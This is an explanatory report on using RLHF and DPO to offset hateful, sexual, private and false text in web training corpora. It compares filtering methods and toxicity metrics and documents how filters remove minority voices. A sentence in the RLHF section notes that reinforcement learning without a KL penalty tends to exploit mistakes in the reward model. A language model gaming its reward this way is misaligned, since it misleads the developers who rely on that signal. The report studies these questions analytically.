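# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a fix for uncurated web training data: what it removes and what it leaves

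## How a language model is trained on web text and then on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for changing how a large language model answers, applied after its main training. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Developers use RLHF to turn language models into helpful assistants. They have also used it to address an older problem, the hateful, false, private or dangerous text in the web data that makes up much of a model's training material. Many developers left much of that text in and relied on later training to steer what the model would say. How well this works depends on what each stage of training does and on what "removing" something from a model means.

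### Pretraining and the base model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives passages from a huge corpus, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it) to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. The main pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, contained 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

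Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token of web text, without marking any sentence as true, kind or safe. On a page of racist comments, the best prediction is usually another racist comment. The resulting network, called the base model, therefore continues a text the way similar texts in its training data continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that if half of all people hold some misconception, a model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

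Base models produce abusive text with very little prompting. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) sampled text from GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL with no prompt beyond a start marker. For each model, the most toxic of 100 samples scored above 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. CTRL can be set to produce web text or Wikipedia text, and its unprompted output was clearly less toxic on the Wikipedia setting. But when prompted with the openings of sentences from the web, CTRL on the Wikipedia setting was nearly as toxic as the rest. So a base model can write in many styles, and its prompt strongly influences which one it uses. Toxicity can also come from training data other than web pages. GPT-1 was trained on books and was more toxic than GPT-2, which Gehman and colleagues tentatively attribute to the books' contents.

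### Quality filtering and harm filtering

"Uncurated" is a loose word for these corpora, because developers nearly always clean a web crawl before training on it. A crawl, such as the public Common Crawl, is an automated copy of many web pages, including their menus, spam and repeated boilerplate. Developers pick out the languages they want, throw away badly formed pages and delete duplicates. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering, and lists GPT-3 among the models whose makers did the first two.

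Quality filtering removes poor text using hand-written rules, a classifier trained to recognise good writing, or a cut-off on a statistic such as how badly a language model predicts the page. Deduplication mostly works by comparing overlapping runs of words. It also has a safety benefit. Wang and colleagues cite findings that it reduces verbatim memorisation and makes it harder to extract private text from a model.

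Harm filtering removes text with unwanted content, such as hateful, sexual or dangerous material. The crudest method is a list of banned words. The developers of C4, a widely used cleaned crawl, filtered it with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) notes that this also removed harmless uses of the same words. Other developers score each document with a toxicity classifier and drop those that score too high.

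When people call a training corpus uncurated, they usually mean that the developer filtered it for harm lightly or not at all. Most quality filters will still pass a fluent, well-punctuated racist essay, and they may reject a misspelt post by someone describing the abuse they suffered. Outsiders often can't check how a corpus was filtered. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, criticized developers for often keeping pretraining data unreleased and documenting it too thinly for anyone to reproduce.

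### Training on human feedback

The standard account of RLHF for chat models comes from the paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their skill at spotting harmful outputs, and then trained the model in three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations, about 13,000 prompts' worth. The objective is still to predict the next token. Only the text is different.
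2. Reward modelling. On about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the team fitted a reward model, a network that outputs a single number for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other.
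3. Reinforcement learning. This step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The language model produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifted the weights towards answers with higher scores. A KL penalty lowered the reward as the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the supervised model. Without it, training tends to find answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model.

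Training on human feedback made GPT-3 much more useful but only modestly less toxic. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in labelling the training data, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from fairly noisy choices. Over 96% of the data was in English. The team says explicitly that the result follows the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not human values in general.

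Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has since become common. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it is still designed to keep the tuned model close to the one it started from. In this report, "feedback tuning" refers to both RLHF and DPO.

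Tuning sets have grown considerably since InstructGPT. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, trained on 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. This is still tiny compared with pretraining. If every answer were a thousand tokens long, which is a guess, the whole tuning set would be about 0.04% of the size of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens.

Language models now write many of the judgements used in "human" feedback. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a DPO stage built on synthetic preferences. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models, language models labelled answer pairs using nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators. Cost is an obvious reason. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference example at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one at one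 to two cents. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget they tried, up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and then only for helpfulness on two of three base models.

It is less clear how far to trust those comparisons, because an AI judge also graded the results and may overrate models that learned from AI preferences. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. That is reassuring, but the sample is small and both annotators co-wrote the paper.

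### How researchers measure toxicity

Most of the evidence on harmful language rests on automatic scores, and for years most of those scores came from one tool, Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built this free service to help moderate online comments. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

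Welbl and colleagues read a Perspective API score as the probability that a text is toxic, so a score of 0.9 means more certainty than a score of 0.6, not worse abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt even that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, a mix that no real corpus has.

RealToxicityPrompts turns these scores into a test of language models. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The model under test receives the first half and continues it 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. Two numbers come out:

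- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5.

For GPT-3, on prompts that were not themselves toxic, these measures were 0.52 and 0.50. The second is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, not the share of GPT-3's output that was toxic. If every prompt carries the same risk, a chance of only 2.7% per continuation is enough to produce that figure. The measure is deliberately sensitive to rare events, which suits a system that answers millions of people.

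Hostility in polite words is harder to deal with than insults and swearing, and researchers often use the *ToxiGen* dataset to study it. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or profanity. They built the dataset to train and test toxicity classifiers, which tend to treat the mere mention of a minority as a sign of abuse. Developers have since also used it to test language models.

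These classifiers flag harmless text and miss abuse. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, report that it also flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often. One cause is training data in which dialect and identity words happen to occur alongside toxic labels, according to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Veiled abuse gets through. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), a benchmark of such failures, examples of blackmail averaged 68.2% on the human toxicity scale and 15.7% on Perspective's. Harmless texts chosen to trigger the classifier scored 5.4% with people and 80.9% with Perspective. Accuracy also varies by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English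 scored 0.97.

These mistakes matter more as models get cleaner. Welbl and colleagues had people rate outputs from strongly detoxified models, and most of the outputs with very high Perspective scores were false alarms. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Still, the human ratings fell along with the automatic ones across the methods they compared. A large drop in the score therefore probably reflects a real drop in open abuse, but a small difference between two low-scoring models may not reflect any real difference.

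Comparisons across years are even less reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the Perspective classifier without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts with a later version, and the number classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the same outputs also moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd on a public leaderboard of 37 models. Some developers use Perspective both to filter their training text and to grade the finished model, so the filter's errors don't show up in the grade.

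Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits its definition of toxicity. Guard models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a written prompt, which can differ between studies.

### Four senses of "remove"

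People who say that training removed something harmful from a model can mean quite different things. Take a racial slur as the example.

- The text leaves the corpus. No training document contains the slur, and one can check by searching. Only work on the data can achieve this, since feedback tuning starts after the base model has already learned from the text.
- The knowledge or skill is absent from the model. The model cannot define the slur, recognise it or use it, however one asks. Deleting documents doesn't guarantee this, because a model may piece the meaning together from other text.
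- The behaviour is rare in ordinary use. The model knows the word and almost never uses it against anyone. Feedback tuning aims at this directly, and for many purposes it is the better outcome: a model that helps moderate a forum has to recognise slurs.
- The behaviour stays rare under pressure or further training. The model still doesn't use the slur abusively when someone writes a prompt designed to draw it out, or when someone with access to the weights trains the model a little more. Tests with ordinary prompts cannot establish this, however low the scores are.

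## What harmful material web corpora contain

Harmful text in web corpora falls into six main kinds: hateful or abusive language, sexual material, personal data, falsehoods, stereotyped associations and dangerous technical instructions. Researchers have mostly counted hate and sexual material, for which word lists and classifiers already existed. Their estimates run from well under 1% of documents to nearly 18%, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in how they counted.

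### Hateful and sexual pages

In an early count, Luccioni and Viviano's *What's in the Box?* (2021) sampled a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release from late 2020 and searched the 5.8 million pages in one language for hate speech. A neural classifier trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%. If the sample was typical, the full crawl held between 23 and 37 million hateful pages in that language. A separate list of terms from adult websites matched 2.36% of the sampled pages.

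The three hate figures are less comparable than they seem because the methods caught different material. The word list caught racial slurs, while the statistical classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages the neural classifier flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The 6.38% figure also depends on Luccioni and Viviano's threshold of at least three listed terms per page. A threshold of one term would have given 17.78%, and a threshold of ten would have given 1.16%.

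They also checked whether quality filtering would have removed this material. They ranked pages by how well a language model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia could predict them, and split the ranking into thirds. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the worst third and only 0.08% of the best. The gap was much smaller for hate. The word list flagged 8.26% of the worst third and 6.19% of the best, and the statistical classifier flagged 5.09% and 3.47%. The neural classifier flagged almost equal shares, 5.66% and 5.77%. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports a similar result on a crawl from August 2024. A filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia discarded 15% of the sentences tested, but kept about nine in ten of those that harm filters had flagged.

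Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (*Towards Safer Pretraining*, 2025) tried to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They had GPT-4o sort a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer cleaned crawl, into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". For example, a history of race riots is topical, and a page endorsing terrorism is toxic. A page can fall into more than one category of harm, so the category counts add up to more than the totals.

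| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, including misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

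The two cleaned corpora contain much less sexual material than the raw crawl, but FineWeb contains more text that encourages self-harm. Quality filters remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else, including health pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute the higher topical figures to this effect, which may also explain the self-harm figure.

In a test on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand, 87% of the pages GPT-4o labelled toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of all the toxic pages. For hate and violence, those figures fell to 73% and 61%, largely because of pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. About a third of the test pages were toxic, but on the ordinary web harmless pages outnumber toxic ones by more than twenty to one, so a larger share of GPT-4o's toxic labels could be wrong there.

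*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) scored every document in a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more held 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the sample. At that rate, Olmo 3's full 5.9 trillion tokens would include about 325 billion flagged ones. These figures may well be too high, because the classifier comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), whose team preferred strict filters that let little harmful text through. Such filters tend to catch harmless text as well.

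Most of these audits cover only English. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. They trained a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on a small sample of each. A tokenizer gives frequent strings their own tokens, so phrases that polluted pages repeat often enough enter its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found varying amounts of such pollution in many of the open corpora. Pollution in the crawls was heavy and changed over time, so a fixed word list would probably go out of date.

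Older printed text also contains harmful material. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) used a language model to rate public-domain books and newspapers on five kinds of toxicity, and the model gave up to 3% of texts the highest score.

### Llama 2's 0.2%

*Llama 2* (2023) reports a much lower figure for the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 2 models, which Meta deliberately did not filter for toxicity. Meta's team scored each line of the English documents in a 10% sample, using a classifier trained on the ToxiGen statements, and averaged the scores within each document. About 0.2% of documents averaged 0.5 or more.

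Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so if the flagged 0.2% of documents are of average length, they contain about 4 billion tokens, equivalent to 40,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. But a few toxic lines are enough to give a short document a high average, so the flagged documents may be shorter than most, and the true total could be lower.

Averaging also hides short toxic passages in long documents. A 100-line news page might end with five lines of racist comments. If those five lines score 0.95 and the others 0.02, the page averages about 0.07 and counts as clean. At these scores, more than half the lines would have to be toxic for the page to reach 0.5. So the 0.2% is roughly the share of documents that are toxic throughout. The share containing some toxic text must be higher, and the model trains on those passages too.

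*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, counts a document as toxic if a classifier flags any sentence in it. By this rule, 5.75% of documents in C4 were toxic, as were 16.47% in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

The any-sentence rule has its own bias, against long documents. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 2,000, a paper with 200 harmless sentences has almost a 10% chance of counting as toxic. This might be why 10.5% of documents in S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, counted as toxic, well above the share in C4.

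### Why the estimates differ so much

Luccioni and Viviano found hate on 4% to 6% of Common Crawl pages, and Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate and violence on 0.2%. Including topical pages in that category raises the second figure to only 1.4%. The crawls were from different dates, and GPT-4o missed some hateful pages, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of twenty times or more. The difference in definitions probably matters most. Word lists and classifiers trained on social media flag hostile language wherever it appears, while Mendu and colleagues asked whether the page promotes hatred.

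Pages that quote or explain harmful material can inflate estimates of how much of it a corpus contains. In FineWeb, these pages outnumber toxic ones by almost three to one, so a detector that counted both as toxic would overestimate the toxic share several times over.

Thresholds have a similarly large effect on how much text is flagged. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, used one classifier for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit text. A cut-off of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. The stricter cut-off gave better general performance, but *Dolma* used the looser one to keep enough tokens. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) checked scores by hand and counted only text scoring above 0.99 as toxic.

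Word lists and classifiers can give very different estimates of how much harmful material a corpus contains. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that a word list flagged only 0.01% of C4's documents, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's developers had already used a word list to remove pages, so a second one found almost nothing. On peS2o, a cleaned collection of academic papers, the word list flagged 17% and the classifier 9.56%. It seems more plausible that academic papers use many of the listed words for other purposes than that they are more abusive than the web.

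Classifiers also disagree with one another. In the comparison in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the hate classifier that Dolma's developers used flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

People often wouldn't remove what these tools flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences from Common Crawl they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that four common filters flagged. One flagged sentence described how to examine a wart. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, so a student might find a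 sentence offensive and still want it in the corpus. For both reasons, 88.5% shouldn't be read as the filters' general error rate.

### Harms that toxicity scores miss

Stranisci and colleagues also ran guard models, which screen text for a wider range of harms, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Of the sentences that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, 33.9% fell under privacy, 34.7% under intellectual property and 6.7% under indiscriminate weapons, all categories that toxicity filters don't cover.

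**Personal data.** Toxicity scores don't detect personal data such as phone numbers. *What's In My Big Data?* estimates from pattern searches that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. For mC4-en, the English part of a larger crawl, the estimates are 201 million and 4 billion. Some of these belong to organisations, but pattern searches also miss names, medical histories and other details with no fixed format.

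Developers often mask the personal details that are easy to find. Dolma's developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, or dropped the document if it contained more than five of them. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model developed using FineWeb-2, notes that emails and public IP addresses are masked in that corpus but names and phone numbers may remain. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) documents personal information in a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images.

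**Falsehoods.** A false claim can be politely worded, and a page refuting it may use the same words. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for web corpora and looked for "vaccines cause autism" in part of FineWeb-Edu, a collection chosen for educational value. The top results included pages asserting the claim and pages debunking it. Some falsehoods reach crawls through organised campaigns. The paper cites Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

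The closest figure for prevalence comes from Mendu and colleagues, who classed 0.2–0.6% of pages as toxic for ideological harm. That category also includes political radicalisation, and GPT-4o found only 57% of the toxic examples in the hand-labelled pages.

**Stereotyped associations** are patterns across many documents, each of which may be harmless. In Llama 2's corpus, 51% of the documents that used gendered or neutral personal pronouns contained a form of "he", and 28% contained a form of "she". *What's In My Big Data?* compares the average sentiment of sentences mentioning different groups. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive, but sentences with racial terms including "black" were more negative in every corpus tested. A filter that checks one document at a time has no obvious way to find or remove such patterns.

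**Dangerous technical instructions.** Text that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system can read like any other manual, without abusive language. The illegal-activities category in the audit by Mendu and colleagues covers some of this text, mainly on hacking and smuggling, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous scientific knowledge a corpus contains. That knowledge may also be spread across many ordinary technical documents.

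### From a share of text to a model's behaviour

Auditing a corpus can't establish how a given share of harmful text affects a model trained on it. There is no reason to expect 4% toxic pages to produce 4% toxic answers, because a base model follows the style of its prompt. A rare kind of page could strongly affect the answers to some prompts and barely affect the answers to others.

The share of harmful text in a corpus may also differ from the share a model sees in training, because developers repeat some sources and skip parts of others. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile, a widely used open corpus, are duplicates, largely because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. Outsiders may not know about such choices even when they can download the source data, a distinction that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) draws in a study of what developers disclose. To measure the effect of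 harmful text, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different versions of a corpus, which Mendu and colleagues left for future work.

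## Why developers kept web text and relied on later tuning

The developers of some of the first widely used language models avoided the worst of the web by not training on web crawls. Google trained BERT, an early model, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its developers trusted these sources and, as *What Are They Filtering Out?* notes, ran no quality checks or harm filters on them. Later models needed far more text than such sources could supply, so developers turned to the web and had to decide how much of it to discard.

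### From trusted sources to filtered crawls

For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, a corpus that OpenWebText publicly imitates. Those users were not selecting for politeness. Welbl and colleagues report that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's corpus scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective, against 0.6% in C4, which had been cleaned with automatic rules. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study of Common Crawl, gives a likely reason, which is that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and include toxic communities whose upvotes count as much as anyone else's.

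Common Crawl supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI's report on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a simple classifier trained to tell GPT-2's corpus, Wikipedia and books from raw crawl pages. OpenAI kept mostly the pages that scored high, plus some low scorers so that unusual pages weren't all lost. Together with deduplication, this cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the discarded share at about 98.7%.

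Throwing away that much text does not make the rest harmless. Besides the Wikipedia-based filter that kept about nine in ten flagged sentences, Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* tested one that used OpenWebText as its model of good writing. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged share of the text by about a quarter. Their classifier was small, and OpenAI's may have done better, but there is no obvious reason it should have.

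Google's developers instead built C4 by applying fixed rules to the April 2019 crawl. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages to which a language detector assigned less than a 99% probability of being English. They also dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to Dodge and colleagues, the list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

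OpenAI published GPT-3 two years before InstructGPT, so for that model RLHF seems to have been a later repair, not part of the original plan. By the time Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, a developer could plan from the start to leave harmful text in the training data and rely on later tuning.

### Scale and habit

A web crawl is too large for anyone to read in full. C4 has 365 million documents, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,000 years. Reflection AI began with 97 billion distinct web pages for its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reviewing those at the same pace would take about 800,000 years.

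The amount of web text rules out careful human review, but developers can still filter it automatically. OpenAI had already run a quality classifier over 41 monthly crawls for GPT-3, and it could have run a toxicity classifier over the text that remained. Scale explains why harm filters are crude, but a developer's decision to go without one needs another explanation.

Baack gives two more reasons for keeping crawled text in general. Most developers think hand-picked sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, are too small and not varied enough to give the performance they want. Once most models were trained on Common Crawl, leaving it out also made results hard to compare with theirs. BigScience, a year-long research collaboration that set out to build a more open corpus, included a filtered version of the crawl for this second reason.

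### Whose text the filters remove

The main objection to harm filtering is that it removes the wrong text, and the C4 blocklist is the best-documented case. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list and found that it had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The average removed document was more than three times as long as the average one kept, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to remove a document.

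They then sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample they read by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, and several dealt with subjects such as same-sex marriage.

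The results for dialect were the most lopsided. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets, to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates are probably rough, because a model that learned from tweets may misclassify other informal writing on the web. Based on the published figures, documents in African American English made up about 0.11% of the corpus before the blocklist and 0.07% after it, so the blocklist isn't the main reason C4 contains so few of them.

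Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists. A toxicity classifier ought to do better, because its score depends on more than single words. Welbl and colleagues tested this with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it once on C4 and three times on versions of C4 that left out documents scoring above a Perspective threshold. The table gives the toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25) and the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text.

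| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

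On these numbers, the mildest filter looks worthwhile. It cut the toxicity probability on harmless prompts by more than a third and barely affected the prediction of clean text. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model with a third of the parameters, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of that decline may come from training on 78% fewer documents, whether or not the removed ones were toxic, though the team saw no sign of overfitting.

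Filtering also worsened the model's predictions unevenly. It raised the loss more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The loss also rose less for text about European Americans than for text about other ethnic groups. Some of these gaps were new. The unfiltered model had predicted text about male and female actors equally well. It had also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, yet filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans. Welbl and colleagues think less biased classifiers might avoid much of this.

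In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they tested methods applied to a finished GPT-2 model, not corpus filtering. The four methods were further training on non-toxic comments, two ways of steering the model's output, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. One steering method multiplied perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. The other steering method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

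Xu and colleagues blame the same skewed labels that bias toxicity classifiers. The labels are skewed because raters who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and because a lot of real abuse mentions minorities. Any method that learns from such labels can pick up the bias, presumably including a reward model whose raters make the same mistakes. The result is therefore as much a reason to be cautious about feedback tuning as a reason to use it.

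A more recent test suggests that concerns about erasing people also apply to quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of a 2024 crawl and matched about 128,000 mentions of named people in each to a database of gender and origin. They counted how many mentions each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

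| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

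The word list and Dolma's classifier removed mentions of women at up to three times the rate of men. Pornography partly explains this, since pornographic actor was the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women. Perspective removed the groups at nearly the same rate. The quality filters removed far more mentions of everyone, and more of men than of women. These results cover only people notable enough to be in the database, so they are weak evidence about dialects or ordinary members of a minority.

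### The cost of tuning

Tuning took much less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Tuning also required paying contractors, but the team says that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, still cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

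Tuning a finished model that behaves badly takes about one fifty-sixth as much computation as cleaning the corpus and starting again, and the developer can repeat it after changing its mind about what the model should refuse. That is a strong argument for tuning an existing model, but a much weaker one for leaving the next model's corpus unfiltered, because the developer has to pretrain that model anyway. Harm filtering then adds only the computation needed to run the filter, plus the loss of whatever the removed text was worth.

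Ouyang and colleagues suggest combining RLHF with filtering, and their own method gives one reason to do so. Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so they mixed pretraining text back in during that stage. They warn that this can make unwanted behaviour more likely if the pretraining text contains it, and they propose filtering the mixed-in text for toxicity.

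The InstructGPT ratio is also out of date for some developers. Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for Beam on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. But most of that effort went into coding, reasoning and similar skills, so the run is weak evidence of how much compute safety tuning needs now.

### Llama 2's reasons

Meta is the clearest example of a developer deliberately leaving toxic text in its training data. *Llama 2* says this would make the model more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, reduce the risk of accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data, and allow safety tuning with fewer examples.

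There is some evidence for the first. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity detector on top of their models' internal representations. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was only modestly lower with the most heavily filtered model (0.73) than with the unfiltered one (0.78), even though the filter was extreme. An experiment by Longpre and colleagues, cited in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, also found that filtering hurt toxicity detection.

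The C4 audit shows that filtering risks erasing groups, but the size of that risk depends heavily on the filter. Removing every page that contains a listed word is very different from removing the 15% of documents that a classifier scores as most suspect. Meta's argument is therefore stronger against careless filtering than against filtering in general.

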